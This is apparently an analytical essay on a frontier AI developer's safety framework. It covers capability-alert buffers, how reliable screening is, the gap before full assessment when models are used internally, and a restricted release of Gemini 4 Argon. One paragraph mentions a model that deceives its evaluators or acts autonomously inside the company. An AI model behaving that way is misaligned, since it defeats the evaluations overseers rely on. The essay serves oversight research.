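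Both arguments depend on how well the initial screening works. With change-triggered assessment, the buffer must cover the largest rise that the screening could miss, rather than the growth over a fixed interval. Suppose capability doubles every 3.6 months, an assessment takes one month and safeguards take two. If screening always catches a 1.5-fold rise, the alert should be set at about 37% of the critical level. If it could miss a threefold rise, the alert should be set at about 19%. General benchmarks could miss a large rise in one dangerous skill.

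A developer could measure this weakness by applying the screening to pairs of older models it has fully tested for dangerous capabilities. If the screening missed some of the known increases in those capabilities, the developer would need a larger buffer, better screening or a deadline for the next full assessment.

Tying the full assessment to external release leaves another gap, because staff may use a model for months before the public does. Many kinds of misuse require wide access, but a model that deceives its evaluators or acts on its own could do harm inside the company. Version 3.1 partly addresses this by requiring the company to reduce the risk from high-risk internal uses of models that reach its levels for AI research or misalignment. It also provides for checks throughout development but sets no maximum interval between them.

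Restricting access can give a developer more time to finish its safeguards. Mills's *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (2026) reports that Google first released Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes the model as Google's most powerful at the time. But a restricted release does not stop Google from developing its next model, so the buffer for that model continues to shrink.

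The buffer is hardest to set for AI that speeds up AI research. Under the definition the company used for Gemini 3 Pro, a model reaches one of the critical levels when its use has already made AI progress substantially faster. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that the research process has not sped up significantly overall, though AI is automating parts of it. If progress did speed up, every buffer based on the old rate would be too small. With a seven-month doubling time, an alert set at 55% of the critical level is meant to give six months' warning. If the doubling time fell to 3.6 months, a model just below that alert would reach the critical level in 3.1 months, a few days after the next quarterly assessment began.
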